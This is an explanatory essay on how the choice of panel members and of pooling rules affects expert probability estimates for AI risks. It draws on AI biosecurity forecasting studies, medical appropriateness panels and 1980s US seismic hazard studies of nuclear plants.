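# How the choice of participants affects expert probabilities for AI risks

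## How a panel produces a probability, and where its members matter

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting people to state their uncertain beliefs as numbers. An organiser picks a panel, asks each member the same questions and combines the answers into one estimate. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it more narrowly, as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts" about something uncertain in their own field, often as probability distributions. Researchers now use it to estimate how likely AI systems are to cause serious harm.

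A panel's probability depends on the evidence and may also depend on the panel's composition, meaning its members' mix of professions, institutions, regions and prior views. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan counts the choice of experts among the method's key issues. The organisers of a panel on two flame retardants wrote in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* that the combination and type of experts had "most certainly" affected their outcome. This is their judgment from running one panel, and measuring the effect would take at least two panels with different members and the same questions.

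### Why AI risk assessment relies on asking people

An insurer can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, because they have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Tests of AI systems help only a little. A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can show that a system is able to find flaws in software, but not how often attackers would use that ability or how much damage they would do. Elicitation supplies the parts of a risk estimate that researchers cannot measure, and Jackson and colleagues regard it partly as compensation for weak testing. Morgan warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

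The need for expert judgment varies across risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is now robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media, for example, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

Regulation adds to the demand. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, roughly a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The estimate may be qualitative, and expert panels are only one of the suggested sources of information. Signatories must also estimate when their models will reach higher risk levels. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting of the signatories' taskforce where participants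 considered combining the companies' forecasts into an industry view, which would also be a panel, made up entirely of companies that build the models.

Experts may be asked for the probability of a harm itself or of a risk driver, which is a condition or causal step that makes harm more likely or more severe. The UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), for example, lists poverty and unplanned urbanisation in its definition of *underlying disaster risk drivers*. In AI the usual example is competition between developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem in which each company fears losing ground if it spends longer on safety testing, so all of them invest less in safety than they would like, and their relative positions hardly change. An experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe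 choices to being behind. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all push the other way. Experimental support for the mechanism does not establish how likely real companies are to cut their testing next year, so assessors ask people to estimate that probability.

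A panel's estimate of the total risk depends on the probability it gives each driver, such as a race between developers. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious accident has a 4% chance if developers race and a 1% chance if they do not. A panel that puts the chance of a race at 20% implies a total risk of 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.6%. If another panel puts it at 80%, the total is 3.4%. The two panels can agree on every technical question and still differ by about a factor of two because they expect companies to behave differently.

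### From the invitation to the published figure

A study of AI and biological risk shows the stages of producing a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and then how that probability would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, reached certain abilities. The published answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

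A panel's makeup depends on who is invited and who accepts. The institute recruited 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks in the field. It added 22 superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each choice of source affected whose views were counted. For example, people who attend a workshop on AI and biosecurity probably already think the subject is worth their time.

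The list then shrinks because some of the invited experts don't take part. Baret, Révai and colleagues tracked this in a project of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from school tests. The team contacted 170 experts, 119 of them recommended by a core group that already worked with the project. Forty-four replied and 18 finished the survey. Fifteen graduate students also finished it, so students made up nearly half of the final 33. More than half of the experts offered a fee of €800 completed the survey, against fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship of a report. Experts in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy. A panel on competition between AI developers would lose some of the people who have seen that competition from inside for the same reason.

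A selection effect is a difference in the result that arises because the people who answered differ from those who declined or were not asked. A low response rate makes a large selection effect possible but does not by itself prove one, since the 18 finishers may have thought much as the other 152 did.

Panel members have usually read something about the risk before they estimate its probability. In the procedure of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which follows the four-step IDEA protocol, organisers give each expert the full risk model and background material before asking for a first estimate. If that material mentions that an earlier survey arrived at 10%, later answers may drift towards 10%. This is called anchoring, which happens when a number already seen, or the response format, influences a later estimate. A row of tick-boxes that starts at 1% can have the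 same effect on someone whose own figure is one in a million. In the epidemic study, an expert's own baseline of 0.3% may have anchored the estimates that followed.

Experts can also interpret the same question differently. In an early round of the OECD project, some experts rated whether AI could answer the exact questions given, while others took the questions as samples of a broad ability. The team rewrote its instructions and added examples, which reduced the confusion but did not end it. What members have read also affects their estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an expert who overestimates a type of failure because a recent, prominent one is fresh in mind. Organisers don't control what members have read, and it will differ between a panel of engineers and a panel of officials.

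Members of some panels never discuss their views with each other. Members of others meet, or exchange views anonymously between rounds, as the 272 experts did in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study. Discussion can spread knowledge that only one member has. Baret and colleagues held a three-hour online meeting after the first survey, where experts shared recent results and explained how they would now change their ratings. None of them went back to the survey to make those changes, so the recorded ratings still showed disagreement on points where the experts had broadly agreed in the meeting.

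Baret and colleagues list group polarization among the hazards of badly run discussion. This is the tendency of a group that leans one way to lean further that way after discussion. It could lower the probability given by a mostly sceptical panel and raise the one given by a mostly worried panel, widening the gap that the choice of members had already created.

When panelists' forecasts converge after they exchange views, it is hard to tell why. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about a similar epidemic risk, then showed them the results of a relevant laboratory trial together with one another's forecasts. The range of answers narrowed markedly. Because the respondents saw both at once, nobody can say how much of the narrowing came from the trial results and how much from the other forecasts.

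An aggregation rule combines many individual estimates into one. The 0.3% in the epidemic study is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. A different rule could have produced a different headline figure from the same answers.

### Twelve people in two camps

Suppose a panel of 12 people estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe with a fixed definition and date. Everyone in one camp answers 0.1%, and everyone in the other answers 20%, which is 200 times higher. This gap is wide but realistic, because the middle half of the respondents to Parry and colleagues gave answers from 0.005% to 1% before they saw the trial's results, also a factor of 200.

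Three rules for combining the answers are common. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by 12. The median, for a panel with an even number of members, is the average of the two middle answers, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) sets out. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so 0.1% becomes 1 to 999 and 20% becomes 1 to 4. The analyst then multiplies the 12 odds together, takes the twelfth root and converts the result back into a probability. With six people in each camp, the combined odds are the square root of 1/999 × 1/4, or about 1 to 63, which is a probability of 1.6%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) equivalently describes this rule as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

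| Members answering 0.1% and 20% | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 6 and 6 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| 3 and 9 | 15.0% | 20% | 5.9% |

The rows differ only in who is on the panel, and no individual's probability changes. Across them, the mean triples, the geometric mean of odds yields a probability about 15 times higher, and the median rises 200-fold. The median is also the most erratic of the three. It stays at 0.1% as the number of worried members grows from zero to five, then reaches 20% after two more replacements. The mean rises steadily, by about 1.7 percentage points each time a worried member replaces a sceptic.

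The pooling rule (the table's columns) matters as much as the panel's membership (the rows). An evenly split panel yields 10.1% or 1.6%, depending on which rule the analyst chooses after the members have answered. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) matches rules to situations. For instance, geometric pooling is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence. Choosing a rule therefore means assuming something about where the members' answers come from, and the organisers of an AI panel may have little basis for that assumption. The same paper cites studies in which multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above one improved scores in forecasting tournaments. A factor of 1.5 would lower the evenly split panel's probability from 1.6% to 0.2%.

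Analysts can also leave the experts' probabilities uncombined. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests that when experts belong to different schools of thought, it may be better to run each view through the assessment separately. That seems right for the panel of 12, in which six members said 0.1% and six said 20%. None of them believes 10.1% or 1.6%, and a reader learns more from the two groups' answers than from either average.

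### What a larger panel repairs

Who ends up on a panel depends partly on chance, such as who was free that month. The resulting random error shrinks as the panel grows, because unusually high and low answers tend to offset each other, but a larger panel does not reduce a selection effect.

Suppose the field splits evenly between the two camps, so that its mean is 10.1%, but the organiser's list has three sceptics for every worried person, so that its mean is 5.1%. If panels of 12 are drawn at random from a long list like this, their means will vary around 5.1% with a standard error (the typical size of the random miss) of about 2.5 percentage points. The standard error falls to 0.8 points with 120 members and to about 0.25 with 1,200, but a larger panel doesn't reduce the five-point gap between the list and the field. The panel of 1,200 may even mislead readers more, because its narrow margin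 of error excludes the field's actual mean.

A balanced invitation list does not guarantee a balanced panel either. If an organiser invites 60 sceptics and 60 worried people, and 5% of the sceptics and 15% of the worried people accept, the panel has three sceptics and nine worried members, and its mean is 15.0%. Twice as many invitations would produce six and eighteen, with the same mean. Weighting the answers could correct this, but only if someone knew who belongs to the field and what share of it is sceptical, and people disagree about both for AI risk.

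In the OECD project, Baret and colleagues conclude that a small group of experts gives similar aggregate results to a larger one. This helps address concerns about random error, but it is less informative about selection bias. The core group had recommended 13 of the 18 experienced experts who completed the larger survey, and two samples from one professional network can agree closely while sharing a bias.

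### A different number or a more accurate one

Whether a panel's composition changes its probability is a separate question from which composition gives the more accurate probability, though people often confuse the two. Everything so far concerns the first question. If a panel of AI researchers says 15% and a panel of economists says 5%, composition has probably made a difference, but the two figures don't show which panel is closer to the truth.

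Settling that requires knowing what actually happened. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance occurs. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened. The best available substitute is a related question whose answer can be checked.

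Parry and colleagues were able to compare forecasts with an actual result. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs. Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. For the group with LLMs, the median forecast was 16% among superforecasters and 40% among virologists, with the biosecurity experts in between. The actual figure was 5.2%. The choice of participants therefore changed the forecast considerably, and on this question the virologists, who had the most laboratory knowledge, were the least accurate.

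This is one result from small groups. When Parry and colleagues redrew their sample at random many times, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. They call the ordering robust, which seems generous when up to a quarter of the draws did not reproduce it. Accurate forecasts on a question that can be checked also don't establish the answer to one that can't. The 15 respondents who forecast the trial most accurately included ten superforecasters and no virologists. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77 respondents. That difference is small compared with the 200-fold spread among individuals. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters can usefully judge the technical steps of an AI-enabled attack.

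The choice of participants seems to have mattered little in the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study, since experts and superforecasters gave similar risk estimates. However, their agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

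## Medical panels whose membership was varied on purpose

Medical researchers have often put the same questions to panels with different members. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, found 30 studies that compared two or more groups, and 22 that compared different kinds of member within a group. Most of the panels described below judged which patients should get a treatment rather than estimating probabilities, and many used a method that the nonprofit research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed in the 1980s.

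### How the RAND/UCLA method works

The method was originally designed to measure how often doctors perform procedures that patients don't need, and how often they fail to perform ones that patients do need. Clinical trials alone can't settle this because they don't cover every combination of symptoms and test results that doctors see, so the panel extends the trial evidence to the remaining patients. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) defines a procedure as appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

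Organisers first review the research and write a list of scenarios, each describing a type of patient in detail. One scenario for heart treatment is a patient with two diseased arteries, a very positive stress test, a low to moderate surgical risk, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gall bladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery. The organisers then recruit a panel, often on the advice of medical societies, and send each member the review, the scenarios and a set of definitions.

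Panel members first rate every scenario alone, at home, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 means either that the two are about equal or that the member cannot judge. The panel then meets for a day or two with a moderator. Each member gets a sheet showing their own ratings beside the distribution of everyone's, and they mainly discuss the scenarios they disagree on. Each member then rates the scenarios again alone. The moderator does not push for consensus, because the meeting is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misreading.

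A procedure is labelled "inappropriate" for a scenario if the median of the second ratings is 1 to 3, "uncertain" if it is 4 to 6 and "appropriate" if it is 7 to 9. But if the panel is polarised, or its ratings cover the whole scale, the label is "uncertain" whatever the median. For example, if five members give a scenario 8 and four give it 2, the median is 8 but the label is "uncertain". A published median for an AI risk has no such safeguard unless the organisers add one.

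### Panels recruited the same way

Two panels recruited in the same way can still differ by chance. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) measured how much in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. They studied coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. For each procedure, they formed three nine-member panels, each with several specialties. They chose the members by stratified random sampling (random draws within set categories) from a list of experts nominated by the specialty societies. All three panels rated the same scenarios independently.

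In 94% to 96% of scenarios, the heart panels agreed with one another on whether the procedure was inappropriate, and in 92% or 93% they agreed on whether it was necessary. The hysterectomy panels agreed less often about inappropriate use, in 70% to 88% of scenarios.

These percentages look better than they are, because panels that rarely use a label will mostly agree by chance. Researchers correct for this with the kappa statistic:

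kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two panels each call 5% of scenarios inappropriate at random. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the scenarios. If two real panels also call 5% inappropriate but agree on 95% of the scenarios, their kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47. For inappropriate use, Shekelle and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels. For necessary use of the heart procedure, kappa was 0.83.

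Fitch and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on hysterectomy to weaker trial evidence. That explanation would matter for AI, where the evidence is weaker still. The raw percentages support it, but the two kappas for inappropriate use are almost identical, so this comparison doesn't show whether weak evidence makes panels harder to reproduce.

Small disagreements over scenarios became large ones when Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to people who had had the procedures. The share of cases labelled inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning that one panel's criteria could label about twice as many operations inappropriate as another's. The share labelled necessary varied by 20%. A likely reason is that a few scenarios describe most patients. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues, 1998) cites a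 study of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, in which about eight of 300 scenarios covered more than half of the real cases. If two panels differ on one of those eight, their totals will differ a lot even if they agree on nearly everything else.

Other repeated panels in the review by Murphy and colleagues had mixed results. Two panels rated coronary angiography four years apart and gave the same label to 82 of 96 scenarios. The other 14 ratings differed by only one category, in areas where cardiology had changed. Three groups of family doctors, working from the same literature review and draft, wrote similar rules for treating indigestion, but one group's rules for sinusitis were quite unlike the others'. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the choice of individuals has some influence on the outcome, but not a great deal, and warn that most of the studies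 compared very few groups.

Shekelle and colleagues call the method "far from perfect" and advise against using its criteria alone to direct the care of individual patients. *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), a later review that Shekelle co-wrote, is more favourable about using the method to measure overuse and underuse of surgery. The two judgements are compatible, since a method can be good enough for comparing populations but too unreliable for deciding one person's treatment.

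### Specialists against mixed panels

Three studies set a panel from one profession against a mixed one. Scott and Black asked a panel of surgeons and a panel of various specialists about gall bladder removal. Leape and colleagues did the same for carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears an artery in the neck to prevent strokes. Coulter and colleagues (1995), in *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels*, compared nine chiropractors with a panel of nine medical and chiropractic physicians on spinal manipulation for low back pain. Murphy and colleagues bring the results together:

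| Procedure | Appropriate: specialist panel | Appropriate: mixed panel | Inappropriate: specialist panel | Inappropriate: mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gall bladder removal | 29% | 13% | 27% | 50% |
| Carotid endarterectomy, share of scenarios | 24% | 14% | 61% | 70% |
| Carotid endarterectomy, share of patients | 70% | 38% | 19% | 31% |
| Spinal manipulation | 33% | 9% | 45% | 54% |

In every row, the specialists approved their own procedure more often. But even the chiropractors called manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate.

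Some of these gaps may come from which individuals happened to be on each panel rather than from their profession, because each study had only one panel of each kind. The results of Shekelle and colleagues give a rough idea of how much panels can differ by chance. Their panels had the same mix of members but still differed about twofold in the share of patients they labelled inappropriate. The two carotid panels, at 31% and 19%, differed by a factor of 1.6. The procedures were different, so the comparison is loose, but a gap of that size between two panels is not strong evidence by itself that profession matters. All three specialist panels were more favourable, which adds a little evidence, but this would happen about one time in eight even if profession made no difference.

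Better evidence comes from comparing members who sat on the same panel, read the same review and heard the same discussion. A 1996 study by Kahan and colleagues, which Murphy and colleagues also summarise, made this comparison for six procedures. For all six, doctors who performed the procedure rated more scenarios appropriate than primary care doctors did. The gap was widest for coronary angiography, at 58% against 23%, and narrowest for coronary angioplasty (widening a heart artery with a balloon), at 36% against 27%. Performers' ratings were one point higher on average, which can be enough to change a scenario's label. If performers rate a scenario 7 and everyone else rates it 6, a panel of nine would label it uncertain with four performers and appropriate with five.

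When everyone rated again, primary care doctors also moved further towards the panel's first median than their colleagues did. They may have learned something from the people who did the operations, or they may have deferred to them, but it is impossible to tell from the ratings which happened.

An older study by Lomas and colleagues allows a direct, though small, comparison between differences due to chance and differences due to participants' backgrounds. The researchers asked two groups of stroke patients and one group of clinicians to list the situations in which a person who has had a stroke needs to be able to communicate. The two patient groups shared 52% of the situations, while the clinicians' list matched the patients' on only 37%. So nearly half of the situations differed even between the two patient groups, and comparing clinicians with patients added another 15 percentage points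 of mismatch.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that specialists may rate their own technique favourably because they know the research on it better, or because they know too little about the alternatives. The studies can't show which explanation is right. A mixed panel would correct an error if the second is right, but would give less weight to better-informed judgments if the first is. Self-interest may also play a part. Hutchings and Raine report that people whose work would be judged by a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than other panel members were, though they may also have known better which criteria were unworkable.

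### Twenty groups in one experiment

A larger experiment in England had more than one panel of each kind. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) analysed ratings from 346 clinicians in 20 groups. Ten groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and ten mixed GPs with mental health professionals. Sixteen groups met in person and four worked by post. The clinicians rated 64 scenarios about using four mental health treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. The organisers also varied whether the groups that met received a literature review, and whether those groups were told to assume realistic or ideal health service resources.

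The organisers invited random national samples of clinicians instead of asking societies for nominations. This removes the nominators' influence but not the effect of refusals, and only 5.8% of the GPs and 15.5% of the mental health professionals invited to the meetings took part. The GPs who took part were typical of English GPs in age and sex, although Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they may have differed in other ways. An obvious possibility is that they differed in their interest in mental health.

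Profession again made the largest difference. The GPs' first ratings of cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome were about 1.2 points lower than those of the mental health professionals, after adjustment for other factors. The GPs' ratings of antidepressants were about 0.3 points higher. Age and sex had smaller effects, which Carpenter and colleagues consider unlikely to matter except at the margin. These estimates deserve more trust than many earlier ones because the analysis allowed for the similarity between ratings from the same person. If nine people each rate 1,000 scenarios, a study that treats the 9,000 ratings as independent will overstate its precision.

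Whether a group was mixed or GP-only had no significant overall effect. Carpenter and colleagues take this to mean that GPs gave much the same ratings whether or not mental health professionals were in their group. If so, a group's composition affects its median mainly by determining whose ratings are included, and much less by leading one profession to persuade the other. But the result is limited evidence for this, because the analysis measured first ratings by their distance from the group's own median, which makes differences between the medians harder to see. The gaps between the professions also ran in opposite directions for different treatments, so they would partly cancel in an overall average.

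In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) measured how far members' ratings were from their group's median. Among groups that met, they found no significant difference between mixed-profession and GP-only groups. A wide spread of answers therefore doesn't prove that a panel was diverse, since a panel drawn from one profession can disagree just as much and still leave out a body of opinion.

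The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that mixed groups are more accurate. The ratings agreed with published research on 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely in GP-only groups than in mixed ones, and in groups that had received the literature review than in those that had not. Hutchings and Raine still prefer panels with several specialties because these can take account of a wider range of opinions. That is a reasonable argument for fairness and coverage, but it does not establish accuracy. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006) similarly notes that the case for multidisciplinary groups rests largely on logic. RAND's later panels on back and neck pain included people who used spinal manipulation in their practice and people who did not, according to *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness of spinal manipulation*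 (2019).

### Showing each group the other's ratings

Organisers of a panel that mixes professions must also choose what to show members between rounds. One overall average can hide a split between the professions. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, tested showing each group's scores separately in three surveys of patients and health professionals. Two surveys asked which outcomes researchers should always measure after bowel cancer surgery or breast reconstruction, and the third asked what patients should be told before surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. After participants had rated the items in the first round, half saw only their own group's scores, and the other half saw the patients' and professionals' scores separately.

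People changed their ratings about as often, and by about as much, whether they saw only their own group's scores or those of both groups. But patients and professionals agreed on whether to keep 74% to 94% of items when they had seen both groups' scores, compared with 65% to 82% when they had seen only their own group's. Between 3% and 22% of items were kept under one kind of feedback but not the other. A plausible explanation for the difference in agreement is that people move towards whatever scores they are shown, so those who see only their own group's scores move towards their own group.

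The benefit may depend on participants disagreeing at first. MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, found no evidence of a difference between types of feedback in a survey whose participants largely agreed from the start. Brookes and colleagues also point out that nobody can assess the accuracy of such a list, because there is no correct list to compare it with.

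### What carries over to AI probabilities

An appropriateness rating combines how likely the outcomes are with how much the rater cares about them. In *Appropriateness of Care*, McClellan and Brook (1992) asked one panel to rate the appropriateness of carotid endarterectomy in 45 scenarios and to estimate the chances of death and stroke with and without the operation. Murphy and colleagues report that the probabilities matched the ratings poorly, with a significant association for only two of the eight members. In its direct ratings, another panel approved surgery for a swollen abdominal artery in 36% of scenarios, but it would have approved surgery in 49% if it had followed its own survival estimates. Oddone and colleagues combined members' probabilities with the values they placed on the outcomes and found a much closer match to the ratings, with a correlation of 0.88.

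A surgeon who rates an operation one point higher than a GP may expect better results from it, or may mind its risks less. Only a difference in expectations would carry over to a panel asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, because values shouldn't affect that answer. The size of the medical gaps therefore can't be converted into percentage points of AI risk. The scales also differ, since two ratings can be at most eight points apart, while two probabilities for the same risk can differ by a factor of hundreds.

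Surgeons can also learn from seeing patients recover or die after an operation. Nobody on an AI panel has seen the catastrophe in question, so members rely more on theory, analogy and their colleagues' opinions. Professional background might well matter more for AI panels as a result, but the medical studies don't test this.

The direction of the effect in medical panels also may not hold for AI risk panels. Employees of AI companies, like surgeons, might give lower probabilities of harm than outsiders. But specialists in a danger can overrate it, as the virologists surveyed by Parry and colleagues did. Many members of AI risk panels are more like those virologists than like surgeons, because they study the danger for a living.

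The design of the medical studies can be applied to AI risk more readily than their numerical results. An organiser with a long enough list of AI experts could draw two panels from it at random, then give both panels and a third from another profession the same questions and background material. The difference between the two AI panels would show how much the results depend on which experts happened to be chosen. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a ten-point difference between a panel of engineers and a panel of economists reflects their professions or just the particular people who agreed to take part.

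## Earthquake hazard at US nuclear plants, and two ways to limit one expert's influence

The medical panels mostly rated treatments, but two 1980s studies of earthquake hazard produced probabilities, which are as hard to check as those for many AI risks. The studies covered largely the same nuclear plants with different experts and methods, and their estimates differed widely.

### Two studies of the same sites

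A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given level in a given period. Seismicity experts judge where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how large they can get, and ground-motion experts judge how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so scientists have little data on them and often interpret it differently.

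In 1982 the US Geological Survey suggested that regulators assess the chance of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard, like the 1886 Charleston earthquake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The commission also recommended that the industry do its own study, and a group of utilities then funded one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) that covered 56 of the sites.

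Livermore questioned 11 seismicity experts and five ground-motion experts individually, then calculated the hazard for each of the 55 pairings of a seismicity expert with a ground-motion expert. EPRI put its seismicity experts into six teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted three ground-motion models. The studies therefore differed in which experts took part, how those experts worked together and how much influence the analysts had.

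According to the National Research Council, which reviewed the dispute, the two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order of danger. But Livermore's mean probabilities of strong shaking were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) point out in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the medians differed much less, because a few very high estimates can raise a mean without moving a median. Even so, Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of the three sites that the Council used as examples.

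### The fifth ground-motion expert

Some of Livermore's high estimates came from one ground-motion expert, known in the documents as Expert 5. Suppose four of five experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000, and the other puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, and it falls 21-fold if that one expert is dropped. The median is 1 in 100,000 with or without that expert.

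The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) describes how the department's own sites should use the two studies. One option the department recommended was to start from EPRI's median curve and Livermore's median curve without Expert 5. By one estimate, including Expert 5 would have raised the peak acceleration in the guidelines by about 25% to 40%. The effect on probabilities is larger, because they fall steeply as the shaking gets stronger. For example, if doubling the acceleration makes an event five times rarer, a 30% rise in acceleration at a fixed probability corresponds to a probability about 1.8 times as high at a fixed acceleration.

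Leaving out Expert 5 may have been technically sound. But the U.S. Department of Energy owned the buildings, and an owner who drops the highest estimate after seeing all of them invites suspicion. Including Expert 5 also accounted for only part of the gap between the Livermore and EPRI studies. The department noted that Livermore had also used more ground-motion models than EPRI, covering a wide range of opinion, and had elicited its experts' opinions differently.

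### What changed when the experts answered again

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore went back to its experts with a new procedure. Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, describes what had gone wrong with the seismicity questions. Seismologists summarise how often earthquakes happen with the formula

log N = a − bm

where N is the expected number of earthquakes and m is their magnitude. The original questionnaire asked each expert for *a* and *b*, and for the uncertainty in each. Small errors in these two numbers can produce absurd results for large earthquakes. If *a* is 0.5 higher than the expert's best guess and *b* is 0.1 lower, the formula gives 16 times as many earthquakes of magnitude 7. Many such combinations would contradict the record of small earthquakes, but a calculation that treats *a* and *b* as independent includes them anyway.

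In the new procedure, Livermore interviewed the experts instead of sending questionnaires. It showed them curves based on recorded earthquakes beside the curves their earlier answers implied. It then asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes, with upper and lower bounds. The experts hardly changed their preferred values, but their uncertainty shrank a great deal.

The revision cut Livermore's mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 at an acceleration of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. New answers about seismicity accounted for a factor of 5, and new answers about ground motion for a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site.

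The ground-motion result is hard to interpret because the experts had also attended a workshop on the latest research, so new science may explain much of the change. The seismicity result is better evidence about the procedure. Livermore did not ask those experts to redraw their maps of earthquake zones, and their best guesses stayed much the same, yet the mean still fell fivefold. If two panels on AI risk answer differently worded questions, a gap between their results may therefore have nothing to do with who was on them.

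In 1987, Livermore attributed the differences between the studies to technical choices, such as the smallest earthquake that each study counted and whether it corrected for local soil. The National Research Council notes that this did not explain why competent analysts had made such different choices. After Livermore corrected its elicitation, the differences in the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors. The difference in membership can therefore explain little, unless several effects happened to cancel out. Individual experts still mattered, because their assessments differed significantly within each study, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

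### Representing the field instead of the panel

The Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. In the committee's 1997 report, Budnitz and colleagues conclude that hazard studies differ mainly because of their procedures. They propose that every study should aim to represent the views that the whole informed technical community would hold, since a study's expert panel is only a sample of that community.

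The committee defined four levels of study. At Level 1, an integrator (one person or a small team) reads the literature and judges how much weight each view deserves. At Level 2, the integrator also contacts the researchers behind those views. At Level 3, the researchers argue in front of the integrator, who still makes the final assessment. Level 4 adds a panel whose members each assess all the competing views. An integrator leads their discussions and combines their assessments. The choice of level depends on how controversial and important an issue is, and on the money available. One study can use different levels for different issues. For a large bridge in Illinois, the committee suggests a Level 3 study of whether huge earthquakes struck the area in prehistory, and Level 1 for everything else.

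The committee also separated roles that earlier studies had confused. A proponent argues for a particular theory. An evaluator weighs all the theories, including any of their own. An integrator estimates how opinion is distributed across the field and takes responsibility for the result. One person can take different roles at different times, but has to know which role they are in. On an AI panel, an economist who has published a model of races between developers could defend it as a proponent, but would later have to weigh rival models fairly as an evaluator.

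At Level 4, panel members answer twice. After studying the full range of models and data, they give their own estimate and its uncertainty. They then estimate the distribution of views in the informed community. Members who disagree on the science may still agree on that distribution. In one of the committee's test workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could use only one, but they gave very similar weights to the full set of models.

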